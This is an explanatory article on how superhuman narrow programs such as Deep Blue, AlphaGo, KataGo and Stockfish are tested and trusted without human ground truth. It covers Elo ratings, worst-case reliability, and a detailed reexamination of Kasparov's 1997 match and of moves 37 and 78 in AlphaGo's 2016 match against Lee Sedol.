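# Trusting superhuman narrow systems: chess engines, Go programs and protein structure predictors

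## How a program stronger than every expert can be tested

Several computer programs are superhuman at one demanding task, meaning that they outperform the best human experts on average under stated test conditions, not that they are perfect. They are also narrow. A chess engine, for example, only chooses chess moves. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals at the board game Go, in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out by slow laboratory measurement.

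Nobody can vouch for a superhuman program by following its reasoning and agreeing with it. When a chess engine plays a move that a grandmaster would have rejected, the grandmaster can't reliably tell by looking whether the move is brilliant or a blunder. Anyone who could tell could also play at about the engine's level, because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, and they could inspect each one and play the one that passed.

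Experts can still spot some errors, such as an illegal move or a queen thrown away for nothing. Programmers normally check software with unit tests, which compare an output with a known right answer. In a talk quoted in the blog post *Chess Engines* (Chess for All Ages, 2015), developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, said they could write such tests for legality and for terrible moves but not for strategy, because they did not know the correct move themselves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) write more generally in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people are "poor proxies for ground truth" once a model exceeds them. Ground truth is the correct answer, fixed independently of the system under test.

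The Stockfish project judges changes to its chess engine by game results instead of by the moves the engine chooses. Volunteers' computers play each changed version against an older one over tens of thousands of games, and the developers keep the change only if it scores well enough. For version 15 they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, and the volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. Even if many of the rejected changes were near-duplicates, people who knew the engine thoroughly could not tell in advance which changes would improve it.

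### How the programs choose moves

For most of the history of computer chess, engines had two parts, a search function that looked ahead through possible continuations and an evaluation function that scored each position the search reached. The engine then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would always pick its best reply, to give every available move a value. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and identifies the same design in Deep Blue.

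*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish evaluated a position. It used a formula written by human experts, which measured features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the products. A chess player could read the list of features and argue with it. The engine's choice of move was harder to check, because it depended on a search through some 70 million positions a second.

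The same paper introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which started with no human knowledge beyond the rules. It replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose millions of numbers come from training. The network takes in a position, proposes moves by giving each possible move a probability, and estimates how the game will end.

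Search then tests the proposals. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, uses to decide where to look next. Each candidate move gets a priority:

priority = V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

A visit is one position examined during the search. V is the average value of the positions examined so far after a move, and P is the probability the network gave that move. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. The favourite move has V = 0.55, P = 0.6 and 80 visits, which gives it a priority of about 0.631. An alternative has V = 0.50, P = 0.05 and only 3 visits, which gives it a priority of about 0.638, so the next visit goes to the alternative. If nothing good turns up there, its priority drops and the search returns to the favourite. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

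This procedure corrects many, but not all, of the network's mistakes. A move with a probability close to zero gets almost no visits, so the search may miss it even if it is good. Wu addressed this problem during training by adding random noise to the proposals and forcing a minimum number of visits to the moves the noise promoted.

The training data come from self-play, in which the program plays against itself and searches at every turn. The network plays better with search than without it, so the games contain better moves than the network alone would have proposed. Training adjusts the network to predict those moves and the winner. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which produces better games. Wu calls this a feedback loop in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo's main run began with random moves and went through 4.2 million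 games in 19 days. At regular intervals, a new candidate network played 200 test games against the current one and replaced it if it won at least 100.

No person grades the moves in that loop. The rules determine who won each game, and the network learns from those results. Because the games come from self-play, the network learns about the positions that self-play happens to reach and has to extrapolate to all others.

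Chess engines have since moved the same way. In August 2020, Stockfish added a neural evaluation while keeping its older style of search (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). Version 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether, and with it the list of features that people could read. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish team trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, another superhuman engine.

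### The rules of Go

Several of the cases involve Go, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Two stones of the same colour connect if they are next to each other along a line, but not diagonally. Connected stones form a group, which is captured or survives as a whole.

The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. When an opponent fills the last liberty, the group is captured and removed from the board. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player whose stones occupy and surround more of the board wins. White usually receives a few extra points for moving second.

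An eye is an empty space inside a group. An opponent's stone placed in a one-point eye has no liberties, so the move achieves nothing unless it also takes the surrounding group's last liberty. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye after filling every liberty on the outside. Players call a group with two separate eyes alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead even while its stones are still on the board, and good players rarely use moves to remove it.

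An eye is false if the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it. Wu told Go Magic that, by the usual rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it, and real otherwise. The rule fails for a group that forms a loop.

### Where the right answers come from

In games, the most familiar ground truth is the result of play. Anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate without understanding the strategy that led to it. Results test the whole game, but they only rank players. A win shows that the winner did better than that opponent in that game. Two engines that misjudge the same kinds of position may never expose the error by playing each other, which is a concern for programs that learn from self-play.

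Exact solutions let testers check a program without an opponent. A chess tablebase is a database that lists every position with few pieces and its result under perfect play by both sides. Programmers build it by starting from finished games and working backwards through every possibility. The tablebases that Silver and colleagues describe cover positions with up to six pieces and some with seven, whereas a game of chess starts with 32. Even less of Go has been solved. Wu told Go Magic that the largest fully solved board is 5×5 or possibly 5×6, and that KataGo's analysis of 7×7, after months of computing, is a strong guess.

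Wu also points out that under perfect play, a position is a win, a loss or a draw. When an engine displays a 70% chance of winning, the number measures the engine's uncertainty, not a property of the position.

Laboratories can test a predicted protein structure by measuring the protein's actual shape, which does not depend on anyone's prediction, to within some error. The test is fair only if the measurement was not available to the predictor, so CASP, a contest held every two years, collects predictions before the experimental results are made public. Experiments can answer questions that no exhaustive calculation could, but each one takes time and money, and people choose which proteins to measure.

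Where none of these is available, an evaluator can still look for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues tested a chess engine on pairs of positions that looked different but were equivalent, and found that it sometimes gave the two positions opposing valuations. At least one valuation in such a pair must be wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without an expert. Passing the test doesn't show that an engine is right, however, because it could misjudge both positions in the same way.

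### What a rating measures

Game results become a measure of strength through the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For d = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. That could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games. It could equally mean 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses at all, and the rating does not distinguish the two.

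Testers mostly use the formula in reverse, to work out a rating lead from match results. When the Stockfish project compared its neural evaluation with the hand-written one over 60,000 games, the neural version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 rating points, give or take about two.

Ratings also predict the results of games that nobody has played. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should score 76% against C. This prediction assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that whoever beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. That is usually nearly true of ordinary players, but it can fail completely when a player specialises in exploiting one opponent's weakness.

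### Average-case strength and worst-case reliability

Suppose two Go engines play against professionals. The first wins every game except when one rare shape appears, because it misjudges dead groups of that shape as alive. The shape appears once in 1,000 games, so the engine wins 99.9% of the time. The second engine doesn't make this mistake but plays a little less well overall, and wins 98%. The first engine is better by average-case strength, meaning performance over the situations a system usually meets. But if both engines play someone who knows about the shape and can create it in every game, the first loses every game while the second still wins about 98%. The second engine is therefore better by worst-case reliability, meaning performance in the situations least favourable to the system, including those an opponent creates on purpose.

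A rare flaw would hardly change a program's rating. If it turned one win into a loss in every 1,000 games against a well-matched engine, the rating would fall by about 0.7 points. The margin of error in Stockfish's 60,000-game test was about three times as large.

Even if a program has never failed in testing, we can put an upper bound on its failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of it completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

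The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and the future situations come from the same source as the tested ones. An engine that chooses its moves without randomness may repeat the same game against the same opponent, and 1,000 copies of one game count as a single trial. A thousand games without a failure against professionals bound the failure rate only against professionals who play as those did. They don't bound the failure rate against an opponent who searches for the one position in a million that the program misjudges and steers towards it, because the position's rarity hardly matters when an opponent is looking for it.

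Training a program against itself does not guarantee that it can withstand opponents that exploit its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. There was reason to hope that self-play would prevent this. The program faces an opponent of equal strength in every game, so one would expect any weakness that is easy to find to make it lose games until training removed it. Mathematicians have also proved that idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but these proofs do not extend to real training runs.

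## Deep Blue, 1997: how Kasparov misread the machine's moves

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match in New York against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Kasparov won game 1, Deep Blue won games 2 and 6, and the other three were draws, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls.

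Deep Blue combined a 32-processor supercomputer with chips made only for chess, 480 of them according to Hsu (1999) in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. The supercomputer handled the first part of each search and passed the rest to the chips. The machine searched 100 to 200 million positions a second, according to Murray Campbell, one of its designers, in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. It normally looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, and 20 or more in some lines. To score positions, the chips checked for about 8,000 patterns, as Campbell recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). The team decided how much each pattern should count, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine and reported moves that looked wrong.

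The match score is weak evidence of how strong Deep Blue was. Under the Elo formula, 3½ points from six games corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but with so few games, Deep Blue could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. The team also changed the program between games, so the six games tested different versions of it. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report written soon after the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They added that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat the other top grandmasters. People based much of their view of the machine on how they interpreted a few moves rather than on the score.

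### Game 1, move 44: a bug

After 43 moves of game 1, Kasparov had a rook, a bishop and five pawns against Deep Blue's two rooks and four pawns. Two of Kasparov's pawns stood on adjacent columns, at f5 and g6 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row), with no enemy pawn in their way. A pawn that reaches the far edge of the board becomes a queen.

On move 44 Kasparov pushed the first of these pawns to f6. Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook from d5 to d1 (44...Rd1 in chess notation), which did nothing to stop either pawn. Kasparov pushed the other pawn to g7, and the IBM team resigned the game.

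The natural alternative was to check the white king from f5 with the rook. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints analysis by grandmaster John Nunn in which the check also loses if White's king goes to the right square. The strange move therefore probably only shortened a game that was already lost.

Two of Deep Blue's designers have attributed the move to a bug. Feng-hsiung Hsu did so in his 2002 book, *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, by the forum contributor BB+, quotes the passage, which says that the program would have given the check but the bug made it play 44...Rd1. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match, and a member of the team fixed it that night. Campbell gave a similar account to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), saying that the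 program had failed to select a move and picked one at random. Newspapers reported this as new, although Hsu had published it ten years earlier.

Nate Silver's book added the claim that Kasparov could not believe so strong a machine would simply blunder, and decided that it must have looked further ahead than any human could. Boyd (2015) quotes Silver as writing that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell was more cautious. In the excerpt that MacSurfer reproduces, he says only that the bug "may have" misled Kasparov. For Foo's (2014) radio documentary, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, he called the idea "my theory" and said it might not be true. He had heard, but not seen for himself, that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

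### Game 2, moves 36 and 37: an ordinary search

Deep Blue had the white pieces the next day. At move 36 its queen could go to b6 and win two pawns. Chess programs of the time usually took pawns when they could, and Kasparov was counting on that. But taking these pawns would have let Black push a pawn from e5 to e4 and bring the queen into play behind it, and Nunn thought this gave Black considerable counterplay.

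Deep Blue did not go after the two pawns. It first exchanged one pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then put its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), directly in front of the pawn Black wanted to advance. Kasparov now had no active plan, and White's queen and rook gradually broke in on the other side of the board.

Grandmasters admired the moves because they gave up an immediate gain to prevent trouble much later, which computers were supposed to be bad at. Nunn noted that Fritz and Hiarcs, two leading commercial programs, immediately chose to go after the pawns. Michael Khodarkovsky, who was on Kasparov's team, had further reasons for suspicion. *A new era*, which he wrote with Shamkovich, recounts that the machine had played in a familiar, materialistic style in game 1 and then with a strategic skill that few grandmasters have. It had also spent 15 minutes on one move after taking three or four minutes over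 each of the others.

After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. He argued that only the world's best players could find 37.Be4, and he could not see how a machine that found it could miss an easy draw at the end of the same game.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who programmed chess computers. Deep Blue at first preferred the queen move to b6. As the search went deeper, the score for that move dropped below what the shallower search had predicted. Deep Blue had a rule for this situation, which Campbell describes in the oral history: if things were going wrong when the normal time ran out, the program took more. It searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three and found that the bishop move kept White's gains without giving Black counterplay. The long pause was thus a sign that the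 program was working as designed. The missed draw fits the same explanation, because it lay a little deeper than the search could reach. (Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the 15 minutes at move 35, so the two accounts disagree about where the long search took place.)

Later engines provide some independent evidence. Kasparov wrote in 2017 that a laptop engine took less than ten seconds to prefer 37.Be4 slightly to the queen move. *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (Mader, 2006) reports that neither of two leading programs chose 36.axb5, although one ran for a day and the other for two. According to a message that Corbit quotes in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, one version of the program Crafty preferred 36.axb5 after 24 hours and another version preferred the queen move.

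Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) found that three leading engines, Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo, all picked 36.axb5, as Deep Blue had. Komodo also rated the queen move as strong, as long as White followed it with the bishop move instead of grabbing pawns. So Deep Blue's moves were good, though not the only way to win, and a computer could find them without human help. Kasparov's accusation is therefore not needed to explain the moves, although this analysis cannot prove what happened in IBM's machine room in 1997.

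### The resignation

On move 45 Deep Blue's rook attacked Kasparov's queen. Exchanging queens would have left Black with a hopeless position, and Kasparov resigned. Within hours, players following the game on the internet had found a defence. Kasparov could have moved the queen to e3 and let White take a bishop. After a quiet rook move, his queen could have checked the white king again and again. This is called perpetual check, and it leads to a draw because the same position keeps recurring.

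Kasparov had considered giving up the bishop for a few checks but had not worked it out. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, the forum contributor Leto quotes the explanation from Kasparov's 2017 book *Deep Thinking*. Kasparov reasoned that computers are especially good at calculating long series of checks, so a machine that had played this well would never have allowed a draw that way. He used Deep Blue's move as evidence about the position instead of analysing the position, and the move was a mistake. One turn earlier, Deep Blue had moved its king to f1, but in Nunn's analysis it would have won by moving the king into the corner.

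During game 3, a member of IBM's team told the audience that Deep Blue had examined the queen move for several minutes and scored it as a draw, The Independent's *Chess* column reported. In 2007 someone using the engine Rybka found a way for White to keep attacking after the checks ran out. Ten years later, MikeGL, in the same forum thread as Leto, ran Stockfish 8 on that line and found an improvement for Black, after which the engine scored the game as level. One participant still insisted that White was winning. Nobody has proved the draw, because the final position has 20 pieces, counting pawns, and tablebases stop at about seven. It is very probably a draw, in the sense that strong engines have found a defence to every winning attempt that people have shown them.

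### Did the bug decide the match?

Press accounts often confuse the two games. Finley (2012), in *Wired*, did not settle whether the crucial move ended game 1 or came early in game 2, because accounts differed. The article then illustrated the bug with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Seirawan cannot have meant 44...Rd1, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that. The remark fits game 2, and Albert Silver quotes it when discussing that game. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) placed the crucial 44th move in game 2, but the bug occurred on the 44th move of game 1. The mistake is easy to make because Deep Blue's king move to f1 in game 2 was also its 44th.

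In the popular story, the bug made Kasparov overestimate Deep Blue, and that overestimate cost him game 2 and then the match. There is good evidence that Kasparov overestimated the machine by the end of game 2, since he gave that as his reason for resigning. But the evidence that the bug was the cause is Campbell's guess.

Mig Greengard, a long-time aide to Kasparov, told Foo that Kasparov called the guess ridiculous and said the move had no effect on later play. A denial relayed by an aide years later is weak evidence by itself, but what Kasparov said and did in 1997 supports it. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Kasparov was exuberant when he took questions from the audience after game 1, and that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. In a *Time* article that they quote, published two weeks after the match, Kasparov called game 2 decisive and said that the anti-computer strategy had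 worked perfectly in game 1. *Deep Thinking* describes him wondering, just before he resigned game 2, how the "time-wasting computer from game one" could have played such a masterpiece. He would have been less surprised if he had taken 44...Rd1 for a sign of genius.

The match was still level after five games. In game 6 Kasparov made a pawn move in the opening that allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a crushing attack, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had accidentally played two standard moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later gave a different reason, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He had expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight, because machines did not give one up without a concrete return. Deep Blue took the pawn at once, and Kasparov concluded that the IBM team had stored the sacrifice in Deep Blue's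 opening library. If this account is accurate, Kasparov lost the last game because he relied on a general rule about how computers play, not because of the bug.

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov withdrew the main reason for his suspicion and apologised to the Deep Blue team. He now thought the moves that had seemed impossible for a machine were "unique only for the time". He also came to see Deep Blue as very strong but often inaccurate, which made the missed draw easier to understand. He still complained that IBM had not let him see any of the machine's games before the match. He believed that seeing just one earlier move like 37.Be4 would have completely changed his reactions, but he was not sure it would have changed the result.

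### What the logs could settle

If the story about game 1 is true, Kasparov mistook a fault for deep calculation. In game 2, he and several people around him mistook an ordinary search for human intervention. Deep Blue's developers made the opposite mistake of taking good moves for bugs. Campbell recalled in the oral history that the machine often played moves that looked so bad that the team assumed a bug, only to find after a long investigation that every other move lost or made the position much worse. When Benjamin reported a stupid move, the cause was sometimes the search, sometimes the evaluation, and sometimes Benjamin's own error. Even the developers, who knew the machine best, had to trace its calculations to find out which.

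Deep Blue's log made such tracing possible. At each depth of search, it listed the moves under consideration, their scores, the predicted line of play and the time used. Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) reproduces several entries. In game 3, Nunn criticised a king move by Deep Blue as planless. The log shows that the program's top choice was a rook move at one depth, a pawn move at the next and the king move at the one after that. The king move was still its choice when time ran out after 166 seconds. The scores were only a few hundredths of a pawn apart, so the program hardly distinguished between the options, and Nunn's description was fair.

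Nunn, a chess expert, believed in 1998 that Kasparov had missed a win in game 4 by not pushing a pawn on move 51. Komodo later found a rook move that would have saved the game for Deep Blue. The game log shows that Deep Blue had predicted the pawn push during the game and had already found the same rook move in reply.

Kasparov asked for these records at the time, and complained in *Time* of not having received the complete printouts. IBM eventually put the logs on its website. Benjamin, who received copies in 1997, discussed them in the comments below Albert Silver's 2015 article. As another reader quotes the comment, the logs show that each move was the program's first choice just before the program played it. That would rule out a grandmaster overriding the machine, if the logs are genuine. (It is hard to square with 44...Rd1, which by Hsu's account replaced the move that the program had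 chosen, so Benjamin was presumably thinking of the disputed moves in game 2.)

The same reader objected that IBM could have altered the logs before releasing them, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have been convincing. There is no evidence that anyone altered them, but IBM was Kasparov's opponent, the sponsor of the match and the only keeper of the records. IBM soon dismantled the machine, though a demonstration might not have settled the matter anyway. Campbell says Deep Blue was not entirely deterministic, so it could have chosen a different move from the same position even if no one had cheated.

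Kasparov proposed a rematch on terms that would have dealt with part of this problem. He wanted an independent organiser and the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play beforehand while his representative was in the room. IBM declined. Campbell later said that the company had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research.

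## AlphaGo, 2016: move 37, move 78 and the experts' verdicts

For almost two decades after Deep Blue's win, the best Go players could beat every computer. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five games of a match against Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships, for a $1 million prize. AlphaGo won four games to one, and every game ended in a resignation, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

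Many people had expected a different result. Fan Hui ranked far below Lee, so his defeat showed little about how AlphaGo would do against the best players. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported before the match that experts thought Lee might still win. At a press conference transcribed in *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017), Lee reminded reporters that he had predicted he would win every game or lose only one. According to *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), he had expected "an easy victory".

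Four wins in five games correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points. With so few games, though, AlphaGo's true expected score against Lee could plausibly have been anywhere from 28% to 99%. Stronger evidence came from an improved version, which won 60 out of 60 fast online games around New Year 2017 and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. But people mostly remember the Seoul match, like Deep Blue's, for a couple of moves.

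### Game 2, move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2 and placed move 37 at P10, on the fifth line from the right-hand edge and diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the white stone towards the edge, so Black gains influence over the centre while White usually gets the points along the side. Players learn to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, where the strip they give away is narrow. On the fifth line the strip is four lines deep, and the outer four lines hold 240 of the board's 361 points. The computer scientist Regan, in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, first took P10 for a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right side.

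Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly, as a participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls. David Silver, AlphaGo's main programmer, also remembers players suspecting an operator's error. He said in a 2020 interview that the move turned out to be brilliant and ended up winning the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his account.

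They also publish a new account by Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and was watching at DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the games to the staff there. The move surprised Baker, and he paused before trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. Knowing how the program worked did not help the people in the room judge the move, and they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

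Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his own defeat, said he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), and more than 15 according to Regan. Dean quotes Lee as saying later that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move. Lee added, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

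In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, published the same day, Kierulf (2016) partly explained the shoulder hit by pointing out that AlphaGo had already played two odd moves in the opening. It had left the bottom of the board unfinished at move 13, and at move 15 it had made a threat that professionals usually save for much later. The shoulder hit and a follow-up at move 29 made those stones work together, and AlphaGo eventually surrounded about ten points there. This makes the move easier to understand, but Kierulf wrote the explanation already knowing how the game had gone.

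The game lasted another 174 moves, and professionals disagreed about how they went. American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about halfway, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. Regan cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made after his main time ran out. Another professional, Myungwan Kim, saw hardly any mistakes by Lee up to around move 150, according to a participant in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*.

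### What "one in ten thousand" measured

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure came from a network within AlphaGo that predicted which move an expert would choose. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned only from self-play, AlphaGo was first trained on human games. The network gave move 37, played at P10, a probability of about 0.0001.

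The number is therefore a prediction of how likely a human was to play the move. It doesn't measure how good the move was, because a pointless move in an empty corner could get an equally low probability. It is also an estimate rather than a count, since nobody had 10,000 human games that reached this position. A network's estimates for very rare moves could be several times too high or too low without anyone noticing.

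Google DeepMind's current web page omits the reference to humans and gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". AlphaGo chose the move after a search, but this wording could suggest that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play it, or that it found a one-in-ten-thousand idea.

Under a search rule like the one given earlier for KataGo, a move with a probability of 25% would get about 2,500 times as many visits as an equally good one with 0.01%. For P10 to overcome its low probability, the positions that followed it must have scored better than those that followed the alternatives. AlphaGo's search therefore rated the move as good even though the network had predicted that people would not play it. That rating is not independent evidence that the move was good.

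Google gave the same probability for move 78, Lee's best-known move, two games later. This time the move's low probability worked against AlphaGo, because Lee played it and AlphaGo had barely analysed it.

### Game 4, move 78

Lee had lost the first three games and played white in game 4. He planned to take points along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, and invade it at the last minute. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports Redmond's comment that Lee had been trying this since game 2 without success. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game.

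On move 78 Lee put a stone at L11, wedged between two black stones near the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied at K10. Its position collapsed over the following moves, and it resigned after move 180.

Redmond called the wedge brilliant at the press conference and said it had surprised him. Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, reportedly called it divine, according to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016). But the same thread records that two professionals commentating live, Myungwan Kim and Haylee, could not find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly.

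The correct answer was L10, directly below Lee's stone, which would have left the stone with a single liberty. A later page of *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* helps explain why the professionals disagreed. One participant checked video commentaries by Gu Li and Ke Jie and found that both discussed the wedge without considering L10. Another professional, An Younggil, said he had not seen L10 while watching the game. Garlock reports that Redmond had changed his mind about the wedge by the next day, when he had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that it "didn't actually work".

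During the game, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo's mistake was on move 79 but that the program had only detected it at around move 87. Its estimate of its winning chances therefore stayed high for about eight moves, and it chose moves 81, 83 and 85 on a false assessment. A chart of thinking times posted by a participant in the thread shows that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, its reply to the wedge, and took longer only at move 87. Deep Blue had also used extra time when its scores dropped. AlphaGo's drop came too late to help, and its displayed confidence at move 79 would have given observers no warning.

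### Why AlphaGo gave the wrong reply

Silver told the press conference that AlphaGo had learned for itself and so might have "holes in its knowledge", which only very strong players could find. Hassabis said that Lee had pressured the program into mistakes and that the team did not yet know what had happened. They were still trying to understand it at breakfast the next morning, when they went over key points with Redmond.

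A popular explanation is that AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 and so had hardly examined it. This explains why AlphaGo did not expect the move, but it doesn't fully explain the bad reply, because once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo only had to compare its own possible answers. One participant in the thread suggested that AlphaGo was at a disadvantage in doing so, because its search can reuse work from earlier turns and an unexpected move leaves little to reuse. Another replied that the winning estimate did not fall until move 87, so a longer search at move 79 would probably not have found the problem.

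An experiment with Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, supports the second view. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* reports that the program, given the position before move 78, never considered the wedge in about five million playouts, which are roughly equivalent to visits. When the wedge was played for it, Leela Zero answered as AlphaGo had, even after a million playouts, and first departed from AlphaGo's moves at move 83. Two separately trained programs had made the same error, one of them after a very long search. Most likely, their networks gave L10 too low a probability or misjudged the positions after it.

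In the *Move 37* discussion, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, says that Go programs are far better than people at weighing many plausible moves whose effects play out slowly. He says they are weakest in sharp fights, where one exact sequence decides everything, and that professionals still occasionally outcalculate the best programs there. Move 78 led to a sharp fight, whereas Wu says move 37 required weighing slower effects, with no critical tactics to solve.

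### How later engines rate the two moves

*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review by AI Sensei, reports that KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit as move 37, but only after inserting another exchange of moves. Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, mainly because AlphaGo's network was imitating people, while KataGo's learned from self-play.

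But Wu does not think move 37 was the only good move. KataGo's assessment of the game barely changes when AlphaGo plays it, both players had other options that were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. Another participant, who had also consulted stronger engines, called the move very good but not optimal.

KataGo's graph would stay flat at move 37 even if that were the best move on the board, because a position's value under perfect play already assumes that the player to move will find the best move. Only mistakes change the value. The evidence against calling move 37 uniquely brilliant is that other moves score about the same.

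Move 78 fares worse in analysis by later programs. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the wedge. In the Leela Zero experiment, Black still won when the program played both sides from move 83 onwards, despite Black's bad reply at K10. That result deserves little weight because it was one game, and a program that failed to find the wedge or the correct answer to it may also have missed White's best continuation.

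No engine can settle either question for certain, because nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board. KataGo evaluates positions better than AlphaGo did, but it was trained in a similar way and could share some of its errors, as Leela Zero did. The case against move 78 is still firmer than the case for move 37, because it depends on a specific reply, and professionals could work through the variations without trusting an engine. The value of move 37 depends on how a loose group of stones affects the next 50 to 100 moves, and Wu doubts that anyone could explain that judgement in words.

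A move that fails against perfect defence can still be the right one to play. Lee was losing, and quiet, sound moves would probably have lost slowly. Suppose such moves would have won one game in ten, while AlphaGo had a three in ten chance of answering the wedge wrongly and losing. The wedge would then triple Lee's chances. One participant in the forum thread on the wedge argued similarly that it was Lee's best move because it was the most complicated and the most likely to cause a mistake. In 2020, Lee said on television that he thought he had won because luck was on his side, as Kim reports in *Lee Sedol*.

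### From a won game to a good move

Professionals' first reactions to move 37 were harsher than later analysis supports, and several of their first reactions to move 78 were too generous. In both games the player who made the famous move went on to win. But the result of a game depends on all of its moves, so the win doesn't prove that the famous move was brilliant. In game 2, AlphaGo made 106 moves and Lee made 105.

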